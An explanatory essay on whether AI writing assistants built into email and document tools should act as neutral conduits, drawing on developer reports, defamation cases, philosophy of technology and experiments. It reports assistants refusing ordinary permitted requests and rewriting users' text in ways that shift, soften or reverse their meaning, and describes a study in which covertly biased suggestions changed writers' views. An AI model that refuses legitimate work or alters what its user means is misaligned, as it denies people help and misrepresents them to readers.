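# Whether Writing Assistants Built into Email and Document Tools Should Act as Neutral Conduits

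## What embedded writing assistants do, and what "neutral conduit" means

An embedded writing assistant is an AI tool built into a program people already use to write, such as an email client, a word processor or a phone keyboard. It corrects spelling, suggests the next few words, rewrites a paragraph in another tone, drafts a letter from a one-line request and, in the newest versions, sends it. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can do much the same, but people open a chatbot to ask it for something, whereas someone using an embedded assistant is usually already writing to someone else. The potential audience is very large. Gmail has 3 billion users, according to *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, Google's January 2026 announcement of new AI features, though not all of them have every feature.

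Like chatbots, these assistants sometimes decline to help. Some people think a writing tool should help with any letter regardless of its content, just as a telephone line carries any call. Others think a company is partly responsible when its software writes a threatening or fraudulent message. Both sides use the phrase "neutral conduit", but they often mean different things by it.

### How a request becomes a rewrite

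A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It writes a passage by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text so far and repeating. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions, and to decline some of them. When a user asks for a friendlier version of an email, the writing assistant gives the model the email and an instruction, and the model writes a new passage from the first word on. Unlike a copy-editor, who changes some words and leaves the rest in place, the model has to generate even the sentences it keeps from the original.

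A writing assistant's model rarely receives the user's words alone. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), an Apple talk for app makers, distinguishes the prompt, which may come from the user, from the "instructions", which the app's maker writes and the user need never see. The model receives the instructions first, and Apple trained it to obey them over the prompt. It has around 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), few enough to run on a phone. At the time of the talk, it also powered Writing Tools, Apple's panel for proofreading and rewriting.

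Suppose a woman is writing to a builder who has left her kitchen half finished. She selects her angriest paragraph and clicks "Professional". The app adds its own instruction to the paragraph and submits both. A content filter, a separate classifier that scores text for harm, checks this input. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes the filter that the company supplies to developers. It checks for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, grades each as safe, low, medium or high, and by default blocks anything graded medium or high. If the paragraph passes, the model either writes the new version or declines. A filter then checks the output. Microsoft uses the same set of classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Apple's filters, which it calls guardrails, also check both, so a cleverly worded request that passes the input check can still fail the output check.

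The app's maker still has to decide what the woman sees if something fails. Apple advises that when a person has asked for help and is waiting, the app should explain that it cannot process the request and perhaps offer an alternative. When a feature acts without anyone asking, the app can ignore the error, and the user never learns that a filter caused it.

A refusal, then, can come from a filter or from the model itself, so the model may still refuse requests when the filter is off. An Apple engineer confirmed this in a developer-forum thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, and asked developers to send in "false-refusal" prompts, meaning prompts that are refused even though the provider's own policy would allow them. In another thread, *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a developer reported that the model refused political news stories most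 consistently, and sometimes refused rumours about Apple. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, complained that Microsoft's service refused routine requests such as booking a medical appointment, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their most permissive setting.

Developers post when something breaks, so threads like these can't show how common false refusals are. They do suggest that the rate can change without warning. One contributor to *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update* saw refusals rise from near zero to roughly 30% of requests after an update to Apple's operating system. Another developer, in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, couldn't get a guardrail to accept what the post calls a harmless sporting name.

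### Five levels of assistance

How much of the finished message is the user's own depends on the kind of help the assistant gives. *Understanding AI writing tools and writing assistants*, Microsoft's introduction for Word users, groups together grammar checks, next-word prediction, changes of tone and whole generated texts. It is useful to consider these separately and to add a fifth kind of help, sending the message.

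**Correcting** is the lightest kind of assistance. Gmail's Proofread checks spelling and grammar, but Google's *Proofread your email with Gemini in Gmail* (2026) also lists suggestions on conciseness, sentence structure and word choice, which go partway towards rewriting. Apple's devices run a similar check automatically almost anywhere a person types.

**Suggesting** means offering the next words before the user types them. Gmail's Smart Compose does this by default, and the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*. A user who dislikes the suggestion can keep typing.

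**Rewriting** starts from text the user has already supplied. On a Mac, the user selects a passage and clicks Friendly, Professional or Concise, or describes another change, according to Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac*. Free-form instructions are replacing such fixed buttons. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026) reported that Apple had removed the old panel from its test software in favour of plain-language requests to Siri, although Apple's *iPhone User Guide* still directs people without the new Siri to Writing Tools. Gmail also began accepting custom editing instructions in July, according to Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026). A user can now ask Gmail to add a missing detail to the second line, and an assistant that supplies the detail itself is doing more than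 rewriting.

**Drafting** means writing a message from the user's description. According to *Copilot in Outlook* (Vargas, 2026), Microsoft's Copilot writes directly in the Outlook message window and asks about goal, audience and tone as it goes. Gmail's "Help me write" takes details such as flight times and hotel booking codes from the user's other emails and files without explicit instructions, according to Google, so a draft can contain facts the user never typed. On a Mac, the Compose button in Writing Tools passes the request to ChatGPT, so an embedded assistant sometimes differs from a public chatbot only in the window the user has open.

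**Sending** is the newest level. Since September 2026, a user working in Google Docs can type "Send an email to my sales team for their review and feedback", and the assistant will write and send the email. Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026) describes a preview card on which the user reviews, edits and confirms the message first. Apple likewise advertises that Write with Siri can compose, edit and send. Outlook goes a little further for one narrow type of message, replies to meeting invitations. Copilot can accept or decline invitations on standing instructions, for example by declining everything with "office hours" in the title, apparently without the user approving each reply.

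A rule that makes sense for one level of assistance can look silly at another. A spelling checker that leaves "murdr" uncorrected in a crime novel probably protects no one. It is much harder to decide whether an assistant should compose and send a threat on a five-word request.

### Withholding help, with and without notice

The most visible way to withhold help is to refuse openly. In advice to its own employees, Microsoft lists what Copilot will not write, including impersonations, discriminatory material and text that infringes copyright. Copilot blocks the prompt "Write a motivational speech by Satya Nadella" and instead proposes a speech inspired by the leadership style of Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The user knows that Copilot has refused and roughly why. In Copilot Chat, users can also switch off one filter for a conversation if their administrator allows it.

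A vague block gives the user much less to go on. In *What about my school paper is Writing Tools not designed to work with?*, posted to Apple's support forum in August 2025, a student asked why the software would not fix the grammar of a college essay. The only explanation on screen was that Writing Tools weren't designed for this type of content. The student tried one paragraph at a time and traced the problem to a mild account of a past love affair, but changing "affair" to "romance" produced the same message. The post received no replies. The message may not always be a true block. Digital Watch's *AI writing tools in Apple's iOS 18.1 come with content restrictions* reported that the 2024 test version showed a warning for swearing, drugs and violence but still offered suggestions. When woolypants (2026), a MacRumors forum user, complained of getting the message about 90% of the time, another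 user replied that clicking Continue produces the rewrite. Even so, a writer who mistakes the warning for a refusal and gives up gets no help.

Software can also leave a word out of its suggestions without any sign of the omission. Two well-known cases predate today's assistants, and popular accounts of both contain errors of detail.

The Daily Beast's *The Apple 'Kill List'* (July 2013) tested the iPhone's spelling suggestions. It expressly excluded autocorrect, although people remember it as a test of that feature. The reporters fed two misspellings of each of roughly 250,000 words into a simulated iPhone, picked out about 20,000 words that looked problematic, and tried twelve more misspellings of each. More than 14,000 words never came up as a correction, although the phone recognised them when spelled properly. Most were obscure, like "nephrotoxin" and "sempstress", but they also included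 "abortion", "rape", "murder", "suicide" and "ammo". A user who typed "abortiom" and double-tapped it got no suggestions.

Apple seems more likely to have excluded at least some of the words deliberately than by accident, but nobody outside the company has shown this, and Apple declined to comment. A crude cut-off for rare words could explain the many missing technical terms, since phones of the time had limited storage. It doesn't explain "murder" well, especially as the same phone suggested "lycanthropy" and an earlier version of the software had completed several of the sensitive words. An executive at Nuance, which made keyboard software, told the reporters that the industry called a list of excluded words a "kill list".

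The Gmail case is better documented because Google explained its decision publicly. Reuters interviewed the product's managers in November 2018, and Global News carried the report as *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*. During testing that January, a company scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and Smart Compose offered "Do you want to meet him?" The team tried several workarounds, found none of them reliable, and barred gendered pronouns from the suggestions. The ban affected under 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have offered something. Google also kept out expletives, slurs, the names of business rivals and mentions of tragic events. The company told Mashable that the pronoun policy was already in place when the feature launched in May, though some accounts mistakenly date it to November. People therefore used the restricted version for about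 six months before the public learned of the policy.

Both users could still write what they wanted, the iPhone user by fixing the typo by hand and the Gmail user by typing "her". But the iPhone case was a refusal in the ordinary sense, because the user asked for help and did not get it, whereas the Gmail user had not asked for anything in particular.

The remaining way is to help, but with something milder than the user wanted. For years the iPhone's autocorrect turned a common swear word into "ducking", until Apple announced a change in June 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Language models make this softening easy to build in. In Apple's talk for app makers, the speakers add one sentence to a diary app's hidden instructions, telling the model to respond to negative entries in an empathetic and wholesome way, and the replies change accordingly. That sentence affects what the app says to the diarist,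 but a similar one behind a rewrite button would change the user's own words, and the woman with the unfinished kitchen might send the builder something kinder than she meant.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a writing assistant a neutral conduit, or wants it to be one, may mean that it refuses nothing, that it does not alter what the user is saying, that it favours no viewpoint over another, or that its maker is not legally liable for what people write with it. An ordinary telephone line comes close to fitting all four meanings, which is probably why the phrase sounds like a single idea. Writing software can fit some of them without fitting the others.

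A tenant writes to her landlord: "The heating has been off for three weeks. I will pay no more rent until you fix it." She asks a writing assistant for a more professional version. Four different assistants might each handle her request differently.

- One refuses nothing. It accepts her email, as it accepts every email, but turns her threat into a hope that the matter can be resolved soon. It leaves landlords' threats of eviction at full strength, and the courts hold its maker liable for the results.
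- One never alters meaning. Whatever it agrees to rewrite keeps every demand intact. But it turns many emails away, tenants' more often than landlords', and its maker is liable too.
- One favours no side. It declines anything that mentions withholding rent or eviction, and waters down the demands in all other emails, whoever wrote them. Its maker is liable as well.
- One has a maker whom nobody can sue, because the legislature has passed a law to that effect. It still refuses some tenants, softens the letters of others and leaves the landlords alone.

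Real products show the same separation. When autocorrect replaced a swear word with "ducking", it changed the message without refusing to help the user. Google stopped Smart Compose from suggesting "him" or "her" so that it would not assume an investor's gender, which made the tool more even-handed by withholding words. Google also states on its help page for "Help me write" that the tool's suggestions "don't represent Google's views, and should not be attributed to Google". A court could accept that the opinions are not Google's and still find the company responsible for harm.

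"Neutral conduit" is most useful as a term for an intermediary with the first two properties, one that serves all content alike and passes it on unaltered. Even-handedness between viewpoints is a separate demand that can also apply to an assistant that refuses some requests. The maker's liability is separate too, since a law could impose or remove it regardless of how much the software refuses. At each of the five levels, the question is whether the assistant should help with a user's message whatever it says and keep its meaning intact, or withhold some help because of the content, as public chatbots do.

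## The argument that a writing assistant is like a typewriter

The simplest reason for thinking that a writing assistant should help with any message is that older writing tools do. A typewriter prints a love letter and a blackmail note equally well, and hardly anyone blames its manufacturer for the blackmail. In steps, the argument is:

1. The maker of a writing tool is not responsible for what people write with it, provided the tool works the same way whatever they write.
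2. An embedded writing assistant works the same way whatever people write.
3. So the maker of the assistant is not responsible for what people write with it.
4. So the maker has no business refusing to help.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth does not follow. Someone who lends a neighbour a typewriter is not to blame for the libel the neighbour types on it, but can still ask for the machine back. To rule out refusals, the argument needs a further premise, for example that a company may refuse to help with a text only if it would be responsible for that text. That is hard to believe, because the lender may take the typewriter back without being responsible for the libel. A duty to help everyone would also rule out refusals, whether it came from the law, as it did for telephone companies, or from the user's right to write without interference. But anyone who could establish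 such a duty would have little need for the comparison with a typewriter, because the duty would rule out refusals by itself.

### A libel on a leased machine

In *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co.*, a 1974 defamation case, New York judges compared a telephone company to the owner of a leased typewriter. In 1969 Donald Jackson, who had a weekly programme on a Buffalo radio station, urged his listeners to call two telephone numbers. Callers heard a recording that accused Leroy Anderson, a bishop in charge of 65 churches, of fathering children by women and girls in his church, among other things. Jackson leased the equipment that played the recordings from the telephone company (Gabrielli, 1974).

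Anderson got a letter from the county's social services department saying that it had no record of him as a putative father, and took it to the company. The head of the local office dialled the number, listened to the recording and referred him to the area manager, who also heard it, read the letter and offered to try to get Jackson to stop. Jackson added new accusations instead. The police had already told Anderson that they had no power to intervene, and the company's lawyers told it that it had neither a right nor a duty to do so. Anderson sued the company.

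In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.*, the trial judge dismissed the case because the company had not published the messages. An appeal court disagreed by three votes to two, holding that a company that did nothing after being warned about the messages had recklessly disregarded whether they were false. New York's highest court then restored the dismissal, adopting Witmer's dissent from the appeal court's decision. Witmer reasoned that someone who leases out a typewriter, a tape recorder or a loudspeaker system is not liable for a libel that the customer spreads with it, even after learning what the message says, because the owner has not helped to prepare the message, controlled its communication or assumed responsibility for it.

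Gabrielli agreed with the result and wrote in a separate opinion that IBM would not be liable for a libel typed on one of its leased typewriters, even if it had notice, and that Xerox would not be liable for copies made on its machines. Only one other judge, Wachtler, joined that opinion. The court backed Witmer's more general comparison, although it too was an illustration in a case about telephones.

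Gabrielli's opinion also shows why freedom from liability does not imply a duty to help. As a public utility, the telephone company had to make its equipment available for any legal use. IBM and Xerox were not public utilities and had no such obligation. IBM presumably could have refused to lease Jackson a typewriter, yet it would not have been liable for his libels if it had leased him one.

A company that refuses some messages does not necessarily become liable for the rest. In the 1990s an impostor opened accounts with Prodigy, an internet provider, in the name of a teenage Boy Scout, and used them to email a threat to a scoutmaster and post vulgar messages on a bulletin board. The boy sued Prodigy, partly on the ground that it had reserved the right to screen the board. Rosenblatt (1999), in *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co.*, rejected the claim for the same New York court. He likened Prodigy's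 email service to a telephone company, and agreed with the lower court that removing vulgarities from some postings would not make Prodigy the publisher of millions of others. An English judge cited the Anderson case that same year but still held that an internet provider was a publisher of the newsgroup postings it redistributed, according to the British case summary *Anderson v New York Telephone Co*.

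### Telephone or telegraph

Both New York opinions distinguish the telephone from the telegraph. A telephone caller speaks to the listener directly, whereas a person sending a telegram handed it to a clerk, who transmitted it to a second clerk, who delivered it. On Witmer's account, both clerks communicated the message to someone else, so the telegraph company published it. Telegraph companies still usually escaped liability for libels because the courts gave them a qualified privilege, a defence that fails if the company acted with malice or bad faith.

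When the tenant asks a writing assistant for a more professional version of her letter about the heating, normally no employee of the software company reads it. If the telegraph company was a publisher because its staff passed the message from hand to hand, the assistant looks more like a telephone. But Gabrielli also stressed that neither the telephone company nor the post office was involved in "preparing or processing the message itself". By that standard, the assistant is more involved in the message than the telegraph company was. A telegraph clerk who received "I will pay no more rent" was supposed to send those words, whereas an assistant may replace them with a hope that the matter can be resolved soon.

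The second comparison seems better here. The telephone company escaped liability, even though its managers had listened to the accusations, because it had taken no part in preparing them. Google does roughly what Prodigy did when it delivers an email that someone typed in Gmail, but when "Help me write" produces the email, Google's software has helped to prepare it.

The typewriter comparison might also depend on where the software runs. Apple's small model runs on the customer's own phone, much as a leased typewriter is used in the customer's office, while other models process each message on a company's servers. But both kinds of model generate wording, which a typewriter does not do.

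### An instrument that understands

A stenographer, who takes dictation in shorthand and types it up, can understand a libel, unlike a typewriter. In defamation law, a writer publishes a libel only when someone other than its target reads it. In *Ostrowe v. Lee*, Cardozo (1931) considered whether a stenographer counts as such a reader. Ostrowe alleged that Lee had dictated a letter accusing Ostrowe of larceny, that the stenographer had transcribed it, and that Ostrowe had received it by post.

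Cardozo held that Lee had published the letter once the stenographer read or transcribed the notes. Earlier courts had already counted telegraph operators, printers' compositors and copyists as readers. Cardozo rejected the objection that nobody can publish a document to the person who wrote it down, replying that the stenographer did the bidding of the defamer, who had used him "as an instrument to give existence to the writing". He added that if reading the notes did not count as publication, a man could dictate a libel to turn his stenographer against the victim, and the victim might have no remedy.

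The court allowed Ostrowe's claim to go ahead. It did not decide how far the law protects ordinary business dictation, and it did not consider whether the stenographer was responsible too, because Ostrowe had sued the man who dictated the letter. The ruling also does not settle whether a language model would count as a reader. Cardozo was concerned with harm to the victim's standing in another person's opinion, which does not obviously happen when the only reader is software.

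Lee could be liable although someone else had put every word on paper, which supports the typewriter argument. A user who orders a defamatory letter from an assistant likewise remains responsible for it. But the maker may be responsible too. Cardozo also conceded that the objection would be fair if the stenographer were "the author of the document" or had written it on his own initiative. A stenographer told to "write something that will get him sacked" has to think of the accusations, and is no longer taking dictation. Even a stenographer who only types may decline to type a blackmail note, and few people would object that the words are someone else's.

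### Whether a tool can be neutral

The typewriter argument draws on a broader view that technology is neutral and only its uses are good or bad. Philosophers seldom defend this view explicitly (Heyndels 2023), but Joseph Pitt did in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs Pitt's reasoning as follows. If artefacts embody values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify those values by examining the artefacts. People cannot do this, so artefacts either embody no values or embody them only in the trivial sense that everything people decide reflects what they value. Pitt asked his opponents to point to the value in a bridge's plans. The plans give the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but they don't identify either number as a moral choice.

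Pitt chose a bridge because of Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which argued that technical things can have political qualities. Winner's most famous example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Robert Moses, the planner responsible, supposedly made them too low for buses in order to keep black New Yorkers, many of whom relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Historians have disputed the story, and Miller assumes it only for the sake of argument. But a bridge too low for buses keeps bus passengers out whatever its builder intended.

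Later philosophers tried to say more exactly when an artefact embodies a value. Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, argue that it does so if its makers designed it for that value and its design can therefore help to achieve that value. A knife's function is separate from the goals it can serve, such as peeling fruit or killing someone, but a sea dike's function of holding back floods is hard to separate from the value of safety. A feature passes Miller's test if it serves a value-laden function and has no other reasonable justification. One example is the dividers on a city bench that stop homeless people from lying down.

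Google's decision to keep "him" and "her" out of Smart Compose reflects a value judgment, since Google blocked the words to avoid assuming anyone's gender. It is less clear whether the words missing from the iPhone's corrections reflect one, because Apple declined to explain why they are missing. A button marked "Professional" seems inherently value-laden, because somebody has to decide what professional writing sounds like.

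The two accounts differ on unplanned effects. Suppose an assistant softens tenants' demands only because of patterns in the text it learned from. On Kroes and van de Poel's account, it would not embody deference to landlords, because nobody designed it to be deferential. Miller might well find a value in it. He discusses an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's, and suggests that such failures can reveal the makers' unspoken assumptions about their users. On either account, a company that learns of the pattern and leaves it alone has chosen to keep it.

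Pitt worried that people would use talk of values in machines to avoid blame. Miller answers that arms companies already avoid blame by calling their weapons neutral tools. Both have a point, but Pitt's view supports the typewriter argument less than it might seem to. If no artefact contains values, then an assistant that refuses half its requests is as neutral as one that refuses none. Pitt also holds people responsible, and that includes those who train and instruct an assistant. Miller could be right about values in technology, and a typewriter would still work the same way whatever its user typed. The typewriter argument requires only the narrower claim that the help does not depend on what the text says.

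Even a typewriter affects its user's writing. Open Culture's *Discover Friedrich Nietzsche's Typewriter* (2019) recounts that Nietzsche took up the Malling-Hansen writing ball, an early typewriter, when his eyesight was failing and reading or writing for more than twenty minutes had become painful. At the end of February 1882 he typed to his friend Heinrich Köselitz that our writing tools work with us on our thoughts. The Nietzsche-Dokumentationszentrum Naumburg's *Die Feder kritzelt* also quotes the next sentence, in which he wondered when he would get his fingers to print a long sentence. He gave up on the troublesome machine after six weeks. The writing ball made long sentences difficult whatever he wanted to say, whereas an assistant can soften a complaint and leave a thank-you note unchanged. Experiments can measure how often assistants make such selective changes.

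### Typewriters and the Romanian police

The typewriter's history gives some reason to worry about control over writing tools. A Romanian decree that took effect on 28 April 1983, under Nicolae Ceaușescu, required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police. According to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, the stated purpose was to stop people from typing anti-Communist leaflets. The restrictions also covered copying machines, which are listed beside typewriters in the contents of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) from earlier that month.

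Registration could help the police because no two typewriters print quite alike. According to Muzeum literatury's *Věra Jirousová's Remington typewriter*, the secret police in Czechoslovakia tried to use the letter shapes and defects of typewriters to identify the people behind samizdat, literature that circulated illegally in typed copies. With a register and samples of type, officers could hope to trace a leaflet to a machine and then to its owner.

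A typewriter prints whatever is typed on it, so the Romanian state under Ceaușescu had to make owners afraid to type leaflets. Because a writing assistant can decline to write a leaflet, a government that dictated its refusal rules could interfere with writing more directly than Ceaușescu's police could, at least for people who had come to depend on the assistant. A Gmail user whose request fails today is in a much better position, because she can type the message herself or try another program without fear of the police.

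The Romanian case supports freedom for writers, though, not freedom from liability for toolmakers. The decree burdened typewriter owners, so protecting manufacturers from lawsuits would not have helped a Romanian who wanted to type a leaflet.

### The comparison at each level of assistance

A writing assistant resembles a typewriter only if it gives the same help with a threat as with an invitation. A defender of the typewriter argument might point out that a language model runs the same kind of calculation on every text, but so does a content filter, whose purpose is to treat texts differently.

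The premise about toolmakers also has limits. The New York cases concerned defamation. Gabrielli wrote of "any legal use" of the telephone, and Witmer read the company's rules as allowing it to act against criminal uses. Neither opinion shows that a toolmaker may knowingly help with a fraud.

Spelling correction is the writing assistance most like a typewriter. Changing "recieve" to "receive" does not depend on the letter's purpose, and it keeps the user's choice of words. If toolmakers are not responsible for what people do with their tools, the maker of a plain spelling checker is not responsible for the letter. An iPhone that would not correct "abortiom" was treating some words differently from others. Gmail's Proofread is less like a typewriter when it suggests different wording.

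Next-word suggestions depend on what the user has typed, but Google is responsible for what Smart Compose suggests, and a user who accepts a suggestion takes responsibility for sending it. If Smart Compose suggested a slur, it would be odd for Google to defend itself by saying that typewriters print slurs too. The argument that a tool should not refuse requests because it has no responsibility for the text also hardly applies here, since a company that leaves a word out of unrequested suggestions is not refusing a request.

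In a rewrite, the woman with the unfinished kitchen supplies the complaint and the model supplies the wording. If the model keeps her claims intact, it has done something like the work of a stenographer who tidies up dictation. If it adds that the builder has cheated other customers, that accusation came from the software, and the maker cannot excuse it by comparing the software to a typewriter. The maker might have good reasons to rewrite angry letters without judging them, but it could not honestly say that its product took no part in preparing them.

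The comparison fails altogether for much of what an assistant drafts. The instruction "Write to his employer and say he steals" contains an accusation but no dates, sums or circumstances, so a model that turns it into a detailed letter has to make them up. The user is still responsible for the accusation, but the maker cannot say that it merely supplied a machine for printing the user's words, because the software composed the letter from an eight-word instruction. The typewriter argument therefore gives no reason to think that the maker is free of liability or has no duty to refuse, although its failure does not prove the opposite.

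Sending an email can be closer to carrying a telephone call than drafting one is, although sending looks like the most active kind of help. Once a Google Docs user has read the preview of an email and confirmed it, delivering it is the kind of service that Rosenblatt compared to a telephone company's. That does not make the drafting neutral, even if one assistant does both. Copilot's automatic replies to meeting invitations are different because the software determines whether an invitation fits the user's standing instruction, a job that people used to give to a secretary.

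## Whether assistants carry a writer's meaning unchanged

The typewriter argument assumes that an assistant works the same way whatever people write. Researchers can test this by giving a model texts from both sides of a dispute, asking it to polish them, and checking whether each text still makes the same point with the same force. In the tests so far, the models often changed what the writers seemed to be saying, and the changes tended to go in the same direction.

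### Polishing posts on contested topics

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft social media posts from one-sentence arguments and to improve posts that people had already published on Twitter. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, school uniforms and Donald Trump. Each request included an instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning". LinkedIn offered a similar improvement button for more than two years before dropping it in 2026.

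The team scored the opinion in every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Five programs each converted the text into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared that list with the averages for texts already labelled "for" and "against". The final score combined the five results, weighting the more accurate programs more heavily. It classified about 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments correctly.

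The main analysis left out rewrites that reversed a tweet's position, because a user would probably reject them. Even so, Google's Gemma 3 12B pushed tweets towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism, and the other models mostly did much the same. One feminist remarked wryly that wanting a better world apparently made her ugly. Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a proud declaration that speaking up for equality made her "unapologetically beautiful", which raised the score from 0.70 to 0.97.

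The rewrites that did switch sides went overwhelmingly in one direction. About 61% of Gemma's rewrites of posts against feminism came out in favour of it, while fewer than 1% of its rewrites of posts supporting feminism came out against it. Some of these reversals seem to result from missed sarcasm. When a climate sceptic mocked the United Nations for being alarmed that ice cracks in summer, another model, Ministral 3 8B, rewrote the post as a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice.

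The team also asked the models to write statements on each topic. A model's rewrites tended to shift people's posts towards the side it took in its own statements, but the correlation was only .41, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. On atheism, the models' own statements were favourable, but their rewrites tended to lean against it. Llama, for example, turned one user's mock proof that God is impossible into a suggestion that people limit God's power by calling miracles impossible. A company therefore can't check whether its assistant preserves writers' meaning just by asking the model for its views.

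### How a small change can grow

Most single edits shift an opinion only slightly. To find out what happens when many people read one another's edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread. If a person's opinion is x, the assistant presents it to readers as

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν (nu) is the opinion the assistant leaves unchanged, and m is the weight the user's own opinion keeps. An m close to 1 means light editing. After reading the edited posts, each person forms a new opinion, a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions they just read. The weight on the starting opinion is called stubbornness.

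Suppose, purely for illustration, that everyone starts at 0.5 with a stubbornness of 0.2, and that m is 0.9 and ν is 0.7. One edit turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, a change of 0.02. People who read posts at 0.52 move to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. When they write again they start from 0.516, and the assistant raises that too, to about 0.534. Opinions stop moving when another round would change nothing, which happens when

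x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07)

The solution is about 0.557, so the group has moved nearly three times as far as one edit would move a single opinion. It never reaches 0.7 because everyone keeps some attachment to their starting view. If stubbornness were 0.5, the group would settle at about 0.518, a smaller shift than a single edit produces. The amplification therefore depends on how easily people influence one another.

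The team also ran simulations on the real follower network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with editing patterns estimated from Gemma's rewrites. When 60% of the simulated users had the assistant edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the initial bias. Nobody yet knows whether real users would behave the same way.

Only part of this applies to private email. An assistant can alter an email as easily as a post, but the effect is amplified only when people read many edited messages on one question, adjust their views and write again. A builder who receives a complaint about an unfinished kitchen reads one message about one job, and is unlikely to average the customer's opinion with his own. A company whose staff argue over a new policy by email, all using the same assistant, would be closer to the model. In most correspondence, the damage would come from a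 single message, such as one in which the assistant rewords a tenant's demand as a hope.

### How readers see the writer

Software scored the opinions in those tests, and it might mistake an enthusiastic style for a stronger view. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, used human readers instead. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political propositions. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the finished text, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people, who weren't told that AI might be involved, read the paragraphs and described the writers.

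With AI help, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. Readers also thought they were better educated and richer. All three models had broadly similar effects. The changes were smaller when the writer had supplied more of the text, averaging 10.5 points when the model had only a rating to work from and 4.8 when it had a finished paragraph to rewrite. Rewriting therefore seems more faithful than drafting, though it still changes how the writer comes across.

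These differences can affect what readers do. In a follow-up experiment, readers decided how much of a real 20p to entrust to the writer of a paragraph, and entrusted about 1.6p more when AI had helped. In another, the AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive. Both effects were largest where the AI had most changed readers' impression of the writer.

The writer's own paragraph may not be the right standard of comparison. Writers preferred the AI version 63% of the time, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Someone with a firm view and a weak prose style may sound hesitant on paper, and a model that makes her sound firm has arguably brought the text closer to what she thinks. This is a good defence of the added clarity and confidence but a poor one of the added extremity, because writers gave an average rating of 35 out of 100 for how acceptable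 it would be to seem more extreme, compared with 81 for seeming clearer.

### Neutral essays and grammar corrections

Heavy use of AI can also make a writer seem to have no opinion. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a built-in model to use as they liked. Of those 55, 12 refused to let it write any of their essay, 16 used it lightly, and 27 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20%, for example, would rise to about 34%.

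The result is harder to interpret because the heavy users chose to rely on AI, and people with no strong view about money may have been happier to let a model write for them. The light users' essays resembled those of the group without AI, so just having an assistant available did not seem to change the writing. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as the other participants were with theirs.

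AI made opinions more extreme in one experiment and more neutral in another, probably because Röttger and colleagues' models always received the writer's position and expressed it forcefully. Someone who only asks a model whether money leads to happiness gives it no position to express, and may get a balanced essay. In both cases, the reader could misunderstand what the writer thinks.

Models can change a writer's meaning even when told to fix only the grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and asked three models to revise them under various instructions, including a grammar-only one. They compared the results with the students' own second drafts, measuring changes in meaning with lists of numbers like those Tsirtsis and colleagues used. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions,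 while the models' revisions were larger and mostly went in one direction, even under the grammar-only instruction.

One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and still concluded that America was not ready. It dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, which now contradicted the conclusion.

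The evidence on grammar has weaknesses. Along with each essay, the models received an expert's comments on its claims, evidence and wording, so some of the changes may have been responses to those comments. The measure can also pick up differences in style as well as meaning. The experiment shows that a general-purpose model may go well beyond grammar when asked to correct it, but not that every "Proofread" button does so.

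### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Next-word suggestions appear while people are still deciding what to say, so they can influence the writer as well as the text. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

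People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue its side. The effect was strongest among those who finished quickly, so haste explains part of it, but it was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts. The stated views of people with a biased assistant shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Few people noticed the bias, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

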